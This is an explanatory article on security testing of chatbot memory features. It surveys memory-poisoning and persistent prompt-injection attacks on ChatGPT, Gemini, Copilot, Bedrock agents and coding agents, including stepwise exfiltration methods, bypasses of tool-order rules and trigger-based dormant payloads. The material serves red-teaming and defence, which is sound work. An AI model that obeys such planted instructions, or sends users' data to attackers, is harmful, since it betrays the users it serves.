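# Security testing of chatbot memory features before release

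## How a chatbot's memory works and what testing before release means

A memory feature is the part of an AI assistant that saves information from one conversation and supplies it in later ones, so that users do not have to repeat themselves. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have one. An attacker can also use the feature to store false information or instructions, which can then affect conversations weeks later. Security testing before release tries to establish how easily an attacker can do this and how much harm results. A tester first has to know where the memory is stored, what writes to it and what reads from it.

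### Why a language model forgets

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Chatting does not change the weights. A company may later train a new model on old chats, but that is not how an assistant recalls one person's habits. Any information the model has about a particular user must therefore be in its input, called the context window, along with the user's messages, the model's replies and any documents.

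A session is one conversation or task that starts with a fresh context window. When a new session starts, the input no longer includes the text of the old one, so the model cannot use any of it.

Memory features give the model some of the information from earlier conversations. This is done by the harness, the software around the model, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), the tools, the memory code and the way documents appear to the model. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes how a security researcher had ChatGPT print its system prompt in 2025. He found the user's saved memories there, in a numbered, dated list under a separate heading. He warns that the model may have invented some details, though he got similar results from two accounts. If he was right, a memory in that version of ChatGPT was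 a line of text that reached the model in the system prompt, along with the developer's instructions.

### Writing, storing and retrieving

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for the cycle. Let M be the memory store, the place where saved information sits: a list, a file, a database of text passages or a graph. Let U be what the user puts in during a session. U has two parts, U = (q, d), where q is the user's own request and d is any further material that the user attaches or links, such as a web page. The memory writer W takes U and the present store and produces new entries, which join the old ones:

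M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M' is the store after the session, and the sign ∪ (union) means "everything in either". In a later session the user enters something new, U'. The retrieval mechanism R picks out the entries that seem to bear on it, and the response generator G, which is the language model, produces the answer y:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Suppose a woman asks for help with a bread recipe, links to a web page that has one, and mentions that her kitchen scales show only grams. Her request is q, the page is d, and W produces the entry "measures in grams". Three weeks later she asks for a pancake recipe, which is U'. R retrieves the entry, and G writes the recipe in grams.

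Putting the first equation into the second makes the security problem visible:

y = G(U', R(U', M ∪ W(U, M)))

The woman closed the bread page three weeks ago, and it is not in U'. But it was part of U, so it can still affect the pancake answer if W turned something on it into an entry. W also receives q and d together. The notation doesn't separate what the woman typed from what a stranger wrote on the page she linked, and a real system separates them only if its developers built in a way to do so.

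The union sign simplifies matters, since it only ever adds. Real memory features also revise and delete, and ChatGPT's current one rewrites continually.

### Four designs

With a **saved list**, the model edits its own memory using a tool, which is a function that the harness offers it. The model emits a structured request, and the harness carries it out and puts the result in the context window. When the woman mentions her scales, the model issues a request to add "measures in grams" to the list. In the simplest version, the harness then loads the whole list into every new session, so R(U', M') is M'. The note about grams is therefore in context whether she asks about pancakes or her tax return.

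A chatbot can save memories without being asked. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports on a study of 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created about 96% of them without the user asking it to remember anything, and the researchers could trace about 84% directly to something the user had said. The 96% shouldn't be treated as a current rate, because the study used a small sample of volunteers and covered saved entries, which are now ChatGPT's legacy option. But it does show that most of what gets saved can depend on the model's own judgement, which an attacker tries to influence.

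**A separate manager.** In this design, a second program writes the memories instead of the model that talks to the user. This manager, often with a language model of its own, observes the exchange and extracts facts from it. Pulipaka and colleagues use Mem0 as their example. After the chat model finishes helping with the bread, the manager goes over the exchange and stores "measures in grams". They point out that because the manager runs asynchronously, the system has already taken in any hostile content by the time extraction begins, so a defence cannot intervene in real time. A tester also has to examine both models, because the manager may store a planted instruction that the chat model ignored.

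Memory systems of this kind often retrieve entries by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each entry and each new question into a long list of numbers. The system then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The entry "Measures in grams" should score high against a question about pancakes and low against one about tax. The system adds only high-scoring entries to the context window.

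**Search over past conversations.** An assistant can also store conversations without extracting facts from them. W files the bread conversation unchanged, and when the user asks the pancake question, R searches the old conversations and returns the passage about the scales. There is no separate sentence "measures in grams" for the user to find and delete. Depending on what the index covers, the search may also return passages from the page she linked.

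**Memory files.** Coding agents, which edit and run software for a user, commonly keep their notes in plain text files inside the project. For example, someone building a recipe website, or the agent itself, might add a line saying that quantities appear in grams. The software running the agent then loads the file when the next session starts. These files are often named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company's coding agent, Codex, gained a command in June 2026 that generates an AGENTS.md file as a starting template for project instructions. The file is stored and copied with the code, so anyone who can change the project can change the memory without taking part in a conversation. Because the agent is supposed to follow the file, a planted line is hard to tell from a legitimate one.

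### ChatGPT's memory after the 2026 changes

ChatGPT has used several of these designs, sometimes at once. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the history. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. The model wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second feature that drew on chat history. It used a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to review many conversations and work out what ChatGPT should remember. For a year dreaming supplemented the saved memories. On June 4, 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new architecture built on dreaming, first to paying users on two plans in the United States.

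OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, describes two versions of memory. The "improved Memory" version continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, while the legacy version keeps an explicit list of separate saved memories. Users can switch between the two where the option is available. Some accounts also have separate switches for saved memories and chat history.

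The newer design fits the notation less well. A closer sketch would be M' = D(H, M), where H is the history of chats and other sources and D is the background process that rewrites the summary. D can also run when nobody is chatting. In OpenAI's example, a note says that the user is going to Singapore in July, and after the trip D changes it to say that the user went. A tester who plants something and inspects the store a minute later may therefore look too early, and OpenAI says that memory updates and deletions can take time to propagate.

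What can go into H matters more for security. Depending on plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Much of the email in an inbox is written by other people, so email is worth testing, although this does not show that a hostile email can plant a memory in ChatGPT today.

Inspecting and clearing memory is also harder than with a list. The summary shown to users is high-level and may leave things out, and the "Sources" panel under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. A planted item may therefore still be in memory when the summary doesn't show it, so testers have to check for its effects in later answers. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may form new memories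 from them if the user turns memory back on. Repeated trials on one account therefore risk carrying material from one trial into the next.

The way ChatGPT retrieves past information has also changed. In 2025 Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT could not search old conversations and instead used a profile and about 40 recent chats. OpenAI now says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, and can show the user a specific past chat as a source.

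### Hostile text and the tools around it

Everything in a context window is text, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. The influence usually ends with the session if the assistant has no memory feature. If it has one, the attacker can target the memory writer W so that the assistant saves something false about the user, which is called memory poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues give a mild example, in which a marketing page plants a false preference for a brand of drinks, and a more serious one, in which the assistant stores a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a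 certain address. Researchers have carried out such attacks on products already in use.

What an attack can do depends on the assistant's tools. Tools that read untrusted content, such as a browser, an email reader or a file viewer, can let in a payload, the text that the attacker plants. Outbound tools, which can send information out or change something outside the chat, let a stored instruction do damage there. The false preference for a drink can do its harm without a tool, because the only harm is a biased recommendation. The note about uploads does nothing until the assistant can upload.

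Companies do not always label tools this way in product announcements. OpenAI lists a feature added on June 8, 2026 that lets users who have connected Gmail or Outlook send an email from within a chat. This is an outbound tool that requires a person's approval, since ChatGPT drafts the email and the user chooses whether to send it. Web search is a much narrower channel than email, but it is also outbound by the definition above, because ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a place or a diet, to word a query that leaves the chat.

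In red teaming, people or programs working for them attack a system so that its developer learns of weaknesses before real attackers use them. Unlike a fixed set of test cases, a red team can change its approach and try again when an attack fails. To test a memory feature, the team has to work across at least two sessions. The hostile content arrives in the first. In a later session, when that content is no longer in the context window, someone asks an ordinary question.

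### What "before release" covers

Assistants are released through a series of changes, though the phrase "testing before release" suggests a finished product that goes out on a single day. The table lists some of the changes to ChatGPT that OpenAI dated between June and October 2026.

| Date (2026) | Change | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Automatically updated memory begins to roll out | Memory feature |
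| June 8 | Sending email from a chat | Outbound tool |
| June 24 | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT | Model |
| July 9 | ChatGPT Work, an agent that acts across connected apps and files | Harness and tools |
| August 6 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users in Chat | Model |
| August 25 | Tasks in Work that start when a new Gmail message arrives | Harness; a new way in for untrusted text |
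| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex | Model, outside Chat |
| October 7 | GPT-6 in Chat; models in Work and Codex unchanged | Model, in Chat only |

A test of the memory feature on June 3 would have been a test before release in the ordinary sense, but it could not have covered email, which came five days later, or GPT-6, which came four months later. A test of GPT-6 without memory would not have covered the product that people used in October either. The answer y depends on W, R and G, and each of the three can change on its own date. The store M' carries over from one version to the next, so an entry that one model saved in June may still be there in October for its successor to act on, with tools that did not exist when the attacker planted it.

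The harness needs the same attention, including parts that look cosmetic. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the way an assistant displays documents, memories and tools can affect whether the model treats text as an instruction, as background or as something to store. They therefore tried to reproduce how each product displays documents and where it places memories, and used a generic set-up only where they could not. Results from testing a model alone through a programming interface are thus weak evidence of how the same model behaves inside a consumer app.

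Testers evaluate a specific combination of model, harness, memory design and tools. "Before release" means before that combination reaches users, whichever part is new. Staged rollouts further complicate the release date. The June memory update, for example, reached some American subscribers weeks before it reached users of the free plan.

"Testing" is ambiguous too, because developers also test memory for quality. In its announcement of the June update, OpenAI described evaluations of whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, respects preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, but mentioned no security tests. It may well have run some without reporting them there. A high recall score doesn't show that a system resists poisoning, because a system that reliably carries forward what it has stored will also carry forward a planted entry.

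## Attacks that outlast the conversation in which they arrive

Closing the chat does not stop an indirect prompt injection if the assistant has saved some of the hostile text to memory. An attack is persistent when the attacker's content has left the context window but still changes what the assistant does in later sessions.

### Defining persistence

Suppose the author of the bread page hid a line in it that gets the assistant to store "the user prefers Brand X flour". A tester can run that first session twice, once with the page as published and once with a copy that lacks the hidden line. Call the resulting memory stores M₁ and M₀. The tester then opens a fresh session with each store and asks the same pancake question, U', which contains nothing from the page. The payload has persisted if

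P(y | U', M₁) ≠ P(y | U', M₀)

where P(y | U', M) is the probability of each possible answer y, given the question and the store. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat both versions.

The clean copy shows whether the model would recommend Brand X, or save a memory for no good reason, even without the attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger warns in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* that ChatGPT sometimes calls its tools at random.

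Under this definition, a stored entry that never affects an answer has not persisted, although the write is still a failure worth recording. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that cross sessions, likewise tracks separately whether an agent retains an unauthorised rule and whether it later adopts it. But a tester who sees no effect in one later session can't conclude that the entry is harmless, because it may affect answers only when a particular subject comes up, as in the Trojan Hippo attack that *PerMIT* (2026) cites.

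*From Storage to Steering* (2026) instead defines an attack as persistent if it still works after k unrelated turns during which the attacker adds nothing. A turn is one exchange, and ten can fit in a single session while the attacker's text stays in the context window. A high k therefore doesn't show that anything survived the end of a session.

Saving an attacker's text to memory can give it more authority than it had on the page it came from. In the agents that *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes, the memory file goes at the front of the system prompt, so anything in it becomes a standing instruction. A timer also wakes the agents, every 30 minutes by default, to carry out the tasks in a second file. If an attacker gets a task into that file, the agent can act on it while the user is away.

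Defences built for a single session can miss attacks that persist in memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions, and that a compromised agent could still appear useful on normal tasks.

### How other attacks differ

Several other attacks also use text that someone planted earlier to make an assistant misbehave. They differ in where that text is and how to remove it.

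| Attack | Where the hostile content is | Who is affected | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt injection | The current context window | The user of that session | Ending the session |
| Memory poisoning | The user's memory store | That user, in later sessions | Deleting every entry derived from the payload |
| Backdoor in the weights | The model itself | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Retraining or replacing the model |
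| Poisoned document in a shared search index | A collection that many users' assistants search | Anyone whose question retrieves it | Removing the document from the index |

An attack can be serious without being persistent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports on ReLeak, a set of three flaws that Cato AI Labs made public on December 3, 2026. An attacker sent an employee an email, and when Copilot processed it during a normal request, Copilot could look up confidential information and send it out, even if the employee never opened the email. The attack did not need to write anything to memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

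If the email stays in the inbox, an unpatched Copilot could read it again a week later. That would be a second injection, because the text would enter the new session through U' rather than the memory store. Deleting the email would prevent this but would not remove a poisoned memory that the email had already planted.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, for example by tampering with its training data. It changes G, the response generator, so clearing the memory store does not remove the backdoor. Memory is harder to distinguish from a shared index. If an assistant searches its user's past conversations and one contains a hostile web page, that page is both a poisoned document and a poisoned memory. It counts as memory poisoning here because the assistant saved it during a session.

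### Two identical memories

Suppose two users each have the entry "the user prefers Brand X" in memory. The first user stated this preference in a chat, but a web page planted the second user's entry. The language model receives the same words in both cases, so the entry has the same effect on its answers. A filter that looks only at wording must either block both entries, which discards a real preference, or allow both, which leaves the attack in place.

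The entries differ only in provenance, the record of where a stored memory came from. *MemHarmBench* likewise holds that a preference the user authorised may legitimately guide later behaviour, but a rule an outsider injected may not. The memory writer W has to record the source when it creates the entry, because nobody can work it out from the stored sentence afterwards. *Zombie Agents* recommends attaching provenance to every memory and applying policy checks when a retrieved memory influences a tool call.

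Provenance identifies the source of a claim, but the claim may still be false, and a user can repeat a false claim from a web page. Provenance is also easily lost. If a background process merges material from the user and from web pages into one summary, as ChatGPT's newer memory might, a label on the whole summary gives little information about the source of any one sentence. A tester can check whether the assistant records and uses provenance by introducing the same harmless preference through the user in one run and through a web page in another. If the assistant treats them identically in later sessions, it is either not recording provenance or not using it.

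### When nobody planted the rule

A man on a train asks for one-sentence answers because his connection is poor. The assistant stores "the user wants one-sentence answers", and a month later it answers his mortgage question in one sentence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memories "silently authoritative" because they begin as passing remarks and are later treated as established knowledge. *PerMIT* notes a related problem in shared memory, where one user's material can contaminate another's even when there is no adversary.

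When an assistant stores a one-time instruction as a general rule, the mistake is a security flaw if the rule removes a check or grants a permission. In the train example, it is an ordinary quality bug. But suppose the man had told the assistant to send one email without asking him first, and it stored that as a general rule. The next hostile email could then exploit the missing safeguard. Neither case is memory poisoning, which requires an attacker whose aims the entry serves.

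Even the harmless version shows a tester that the memory writer turns temporary requests into permanent rules, so the tester should check whether text on a web page can trigger the same mistake.

### Three routes into ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024, a month after ChatGPT gained saved memories, Rehberger reported that outsiders could create them. He tried three ways of getting hostile text into a chat, including a Google Doc and an uploaded image, both of which worked. When he referred to the Google Doc through a connected app, ChatGPT followed the instructions in it and saved each bullet point as a memory, which it then recalled and used in a new chat.

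Rehberger found it harder to write to memory through browsing. ChatGPT fetched his page but would not call the memory tool. He first suspected a fixed rule that blocked tools once a web page was in the conversation, which would have been a strong protection, but further attempts showed that there was no such rule. The memory write succeeded two or three times when the page also asked for an image, and occasionally with a delayed technique he had earlier used against Google's Gemini. He concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model recognising the attack.

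OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that the attack damages the integrity of stored memories and affects all future conversations. His objection is sound, since someone with no access to an account could add to or wipe the data in it.

A release test would have needed only a harmless false fact, placed in a document, an image and a web page in turn. After each attempt, the tester would have checked the memory list and asked a related question in a new chat. The results would have shown some protection for browsing and none for the other two routes. Testers should also count how many entries one file can create, because Rehberger made dozens at once.

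### Leaks that continue in every new chat

False memories can mislead a user, but Rehberger's next attack also stole data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack, which targeted ChatGPT's macOS app. When the user opened an untrusted website or document, ChatGPT stored an instruction from it in memory. The instruction made ChatGPT display an invisible image in every later chat, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies included in the image's web address. The app sent this text to the attacker's server when it fetched the image.

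Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran in each app, and at first only the web version had it. The macOS and Android apps came out later with the same flaw. Memory then extended the leak from one chat to all of them.

Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of the full attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped stored instructions from sending data out through images, but Rehberger says websites and documents could still write memories, so an attacker could still plant such an instruction.

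Testing only the web app, or testing memory in a single chat, would have missed this attack. The tester has to plant an instruction, open new sessions in every app that shares the account's memory, and watch the network traffic from each, since the user's screen shows nothing unusual.

The same combination later turned up in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes a biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction buried in it. A user uploaded it to Copilot and received a normal summary. When the user answered a follow-up question, Copilot saved a memory. From then on, when the user shared a password, Copilot built a preview page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the password in the font's address. Microsoft reported the memory attacks fixed in December 2025 and patched the font route on March 5, 2026. Rehberger thinks the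 memory fix probably consists of further model training and input filtering, which a new payload might get around. He also found that the memory feature was on by default. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, memory actions left no entries in the audit log, so a company that suspected such an attack would have had little to investigate.

### An attack on the summary

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants, can summarise each session with a language model and add the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, described an attack on the summariser in a travel chatbot that the researchers had built.

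1. The attacker persuades the victim to give the chatbot a link to a page about national parks, which contains hidden text.
2. The chatbot fetches the page and answers normally. The hidden text has no visible effect, because it targets the summariser.
3. When the session ends, the summariser receives the conversation with the page inside it. The hidden text imitates the layout of the summariser's own prompt, so the model takes it for the developer's instructions and includes the attacker's orders in the summary.
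4. Several days later the victim returns to book a trip, and the harness loads the summary into the new session.
5. The chatbot books the trip. It also sends the booking details to the attacker's server, using the tool it has for reading web pages.

Unit 42 says this is not a vulnerability in Amazon's platform. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Guardrails, the platform's own filter. The researchers had left Guardrails off, and they give no success rate. Their work shows that the attack is possible in a lightly protected set-up, but not how often it would succeed in a well-configured one.

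The evidence of the attack was in the stored summary and the outgoing web request, so a tester who read only the chatbot's replies would have found nothing wrong in either session. The tester has to wait until the session closes to look for the summary, and should run the whole sequence with Guardrails both on and off, since customers will use both settings.

### Getting around a rule about the order of tools

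By late 2025 OpenAI had added rules to keep memory and untrusted content apart. *ZombieAgent*, the security vendor Radware's account of its own discovery, describes two. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail. It also could not open web addresses that an attacker had put into memory.

Radware found that the first rule worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connector. A file that the user shared could also change memory, since it did not come through a connector. In Radware's demonstration, the file added two instructions to memory. One told ChatGPT to look up a certain email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

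This also got around the second rule, because the web addresses were in the email and not in memory. Another restriction stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, but the attacker could prepare one address for each letter or digit, and ChatGPT could spell out the stolen text by choosing among them. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without sending any data out.

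Nelson, in *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection*, reports that the researchers think memory and connectors make prompt injection attacks more persistent and more widespread than people had thought. Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, through the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd, which reproduced them four days later. OpenAI fixed them on December 16. Radware claims a 100% success rate for one version of the attack but does not say how many attempts it made.

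Each of OpenAI's rules could have passed a test written for that rule. The weakness lay in a sequence of steps: a shared file, a memory write, a new chat, a memory read, and a connector. A tester would have had to try the tools in different orders and across at least two sessions to find it before release.

### Companies that plant their own recommendations

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding attempts by other people, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts with which 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries, tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes.

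Typically the reader clicks a button that offers an AI summary of an article. The link opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks for advice on the same subject.

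According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. Some of the businesses gave health or financial advice, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. A company can therefore try the method at almost no cost, which makes the commercial motive very plausible.

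Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many wrote a memory or changed a recommendation. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. A search of email links also does not show how common the buttons are across the web.

Links that open a chatbot with a request already filled in can defeat simple provenance tracking. The company that made the link wrote the text, but it arrives in the user's request box. A system that labels everything in that box as coming from the user would give the company's instruction the highest level of trust. Testers should therefore include these links and check that the system records who wrote the text as well as which box it arrived in. They can then ask for a recommendation in a new session and compare the answer with one from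 a clean account.

### Copilot and coding agents later in 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched on August 18. One let a pre-filled request run as soon as the page loaded, without the user pressing Enter. Another let such a request collect data from connected apps and send it out inside a web address.

The third flaw affected memory, and the user only had to ask for a summary of a web page to trigger it. Copilot fetched the page, treated hidden text in it as an instruction and wrote the attacker's text to memory. The user received an ordinary summary. In one example, the stored text led Copilot to say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Changing the password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling the device did not remove the entry, which stayed until the user found and deleted it in the memory settings.

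The United Nations University (UNU) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis reported it in December 2025, so the patches took about eight months, and Varonis knows of no real attack that used it. Rehberger had earlier used an uploaded file to write memories in the same consumer product, and Microsoft reported that route fixed on December 6, 2025. Retesting that fix with a web page instead of a file would have taken little effort and might have caught the remaining route long before August.

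Coding agents are also exposed because other software on the same computer can edit their memory files. *Bad Memory* (2026) summarises an attack by Cisco researchers on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious software package changed the agent's global memory files and a setting that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes survived across projects, sessions and restarts of the computer. The paper also cites a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site that distributes them, poisoned agents' memory files. A tester who sent hostile text only through the chat would miss both attacks. To find them, the tester would also have to install an untrusted package or add-on and compare the memory files before and after.

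## Attacks that wait for a trigger

An attacker can poison a chatbot's memory with a payload that takes effect only when a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs in a later session. Until then, the payload stays dormant in the memory store and the assistant behaves normally, possibly for dozens of conversations.

The comparison of two memory stores, M₁ with the planted entry and M₀ without it, gives a more exact definition. Let T be the set of later requests that the two stores lead the assistant to answer differently:

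T = {U' : P(y | U', M₁) ≠ P(y | U', M₀)}

The payload stays dormant while the user's requests fall outside T. With the planted preference for Brand X flour, T covers most baking questions, so a tester would soon come across it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden makes T small or fills it with requests a tester is unlikely to make.

Published attacks are triggered by an ordinary reply from the user, a topic, a fixed phrase, or the retrieval of several records at once. In a slow drift, behaviour changes a little at a time, with no single moment of activation. Each of these has to be tested differently.

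### An ordinary reply

In late 2024 Johann Rehberger tested whether a document could write to the memory of Google's Gemini Advanced. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the result, which OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates to February 11. As a protection, Gemini generally would not call sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this by delaying the call by one turn.

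1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary.
2. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini add a conditional instruction to its own summary. If the user gives one of a few common one-word replies, Gemini is to save certain false facts. The summary ends by offering to say more about Einstein.
3. The user answers the offer.
4. Gemini takes the answer for a request to save the facts and calls the memory tool.

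This trigger comes earlier in the attack than the others in this section. It causes the assistant to save the false facts to memory in the same chat, and once saved they need no further trigger. A tester who uploaded the document, read the summary and checked the memory would have found it empty and passed the product. The tester has to continue for at least one more turn, reply as real users do, and check the memory after each turn. If the assistant ends with a question, the tester should answer it. The Copilot attack with the Einstein biography also waited for a follow-up answer, so the weakness was not limited to Google.

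Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, which an attentive user might catch. But Rehberger had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before he reported its use against memory, and it remained useful to others. SafeBreach (2026) describes how its researchers used the technique when Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent, an example of how a protection that applies only in the turn when hostile text arrives can fail in the next turn.

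### A topic

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies a payload that stays inactive until the user mentions something private. The tests use a simulated email assistant. The paper lists five of the assistant's six tools. Two read the inbox, and three send mail by composing, replying or forwarding. The attacker can only email the user.

When the user asks the assistant to read or search the inbox, the assistant reads the attacker's email and stores its payload in memory. Later, the user asks for help with finance, health, a legal matter, tax or an identity document, and gives personal details. If the attack works, the assistant emails those details to the attacker. Success is easy to check by seeing whether the attacker receives that email.

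The researchers tried four memory designs. Three match designs described earlier: a saved list, a separate manager (Mem0) and a search over past conversations. The search design cuts old conversations into passages of 512 characters and retrieves the eight closest to the user's message. The fourth keeps the whole conversation history in the context window and drops the oldest text when the window is full.

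A program wrote the malicious emails. It generated variants, ran each one against a fresh copy of the assistant, and had a language model score the attempt from 1 to 10 and suggest improvements. The program ran this search separately for each combination of topic, memory design and defence, using one practice case. The researchers then tried the best email from each search on four new cases with different names and wording. With five topics, there were 20 test cases for each memory design.

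To measure dormancy, the researchers planted one email, then ran between 0 and 100 harmless sessions (N) before the user raised the sensitive topic. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defences, the attack often succeeded at N = 0, and its success rate did not steadily decline as N rose to 100. The table gives the share of test cases in which the assistant sent the private details to the attacker after 100 harmless sessions.

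| Model | No memory | Saved list | Mem0 | Search over past conversations | History in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5, using emails optimised for GPT-5-mini | 0% | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% |

The column without memory is the most useful part of the design because it is the control. The attack almost never succeeds when nothing carries over between sessions, so memory must account for nearly all of the success in the other columns. The 5% for Gemini is probably one case in 20, in which the assistant may have found the malicious email in the inbox again.

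In the design with the 100% figure, the attacker's text may still have been in the context window when the user raised the topic, in which case the attack did not have to survive the loss of its original context. Among designs with a separate store, the highest figure is 85% (17 of 20 cases). A 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, and even that is too narrow because the four cases for each topic used the same email. The results for GPT-5 are probably underestimates, since nobody optimised the emails for it. Piet and colleagues also tested four defences, which cut the attack's success rate to 0–5% in most configurations but made the assistant less useful.

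The attack's success depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. The researchers shuffled the same 100 conversations 20 times and repeated the attack against two of the memory designs. The success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the search design and 33 points for the history-in-context design. The maximum possible is about 50 points, when half the shuffles give 100% and half give 0%, so 43 points means that many shuffles gave rates close to 0% or 100%. For the history-in-context design, 14 of the 20 shuffles gave 100% and the other six gave much lower rates.

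Order could plausibly matter when the model reads the whole history. Its effect is harder to explain in the search design, because the similarity between a stored passage and a question does not depend on when the passage arrived. Piet and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in memory content and ordering but do not trace the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, a single sequence of filler conversations could make an attack appear to work always or never, so the tester should shuffle the sequence many times and report the spread as well as the average.

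A test for topic triggers also needs data that an attack could steal, so the later sessions should include realistic but invented bank balances, diagnoses and tax details. The assistant needs a working outbound tool, such as email, and the tester should then read the outgoing mail.

### A fixed phrase

A payload can also wait for an exact word or phrase. AgentPoison, an earlier attack on agents' memories, retrieves poisoned examples whenever the trigger appears in the user's instruction. *MemPoison* (May 2026) describes a backdoor that survives even when the memory writer extracts facts and rewords them, which might be expected to destroy the trigger phrase. The backdoor also remains effective when a defence paraphrases the text or filters out statistically unusual wording.

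*BackdoorAgent* (2026) reports that triggers persisted in 77.97% of attacks on the memory of an agent built on a GPT model, compared with 43.58% of attacks on its planning and 60.28% on its tools. The framework tracks triggers between stages of the agent's workflow, so the figures do not measure how often a trigger survives into a new session.

An attacker who uses a rare phrase as the trigger also has to get that phrase into a later session, perhaps through a second email. This takes extra work but lets the attacker choose when the payload activates. A tester is very unlikely to say the phrase by accident, so the practical test is to plant payloads with known phrases, some rare and some ordinary. The tester then runs one session with the phrase, one without it, and one with a close paraphrase to see how exact the match has to be.

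Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, report what looks like the largest test of payloads that wait for a trigger. The payloads stay in memory or in a document index until a keyword, a role or an event triggers them, and they are often encoded to get past filters. The researchers ran about 1,700 test cases on five systems, finishing in June 2025. ChatGPT carried out the payload in 15.06% of its cases, Claude in 31.50%, Mixtral in 48.75%, LLaMA3 in 49.00% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 70.83%.

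These figures are weak evidence about memory. The paper does not explain how the researchers separated sessions or what memory store they attached to open models such as Mixtral, which do not come with one. It also reports no comparison with memory turned off. An attack would presumably count as a success even if the model decoded the payload and obeyed it at once, without using memory. In one case, Mixtral did activate commands from earlier sessions, and the researchers also demonstrated an attack across sessions on Poe, a chatbot platform. The paper gives no separate success rate for such cases.

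The numbers have other problems. The paper describes identical testing for every model, but Gemini received 96 tests and the others about 400 each. The abstract gives 49% as the highest failure rate, but the results table lists 70.83% for Gemini. The overall rate of 43% is the unweighted average of the five models' rates, while dividing all failures by all tests gives 38% (646 of 1,701). The study also lacks a no-memory control like the one in *Trojan Hippo*. Atta and colleagues describe a plausible class of attack, but a developer could not use their percentages to decide whether a memory feature is ready for release.

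### Records that are harmless apart

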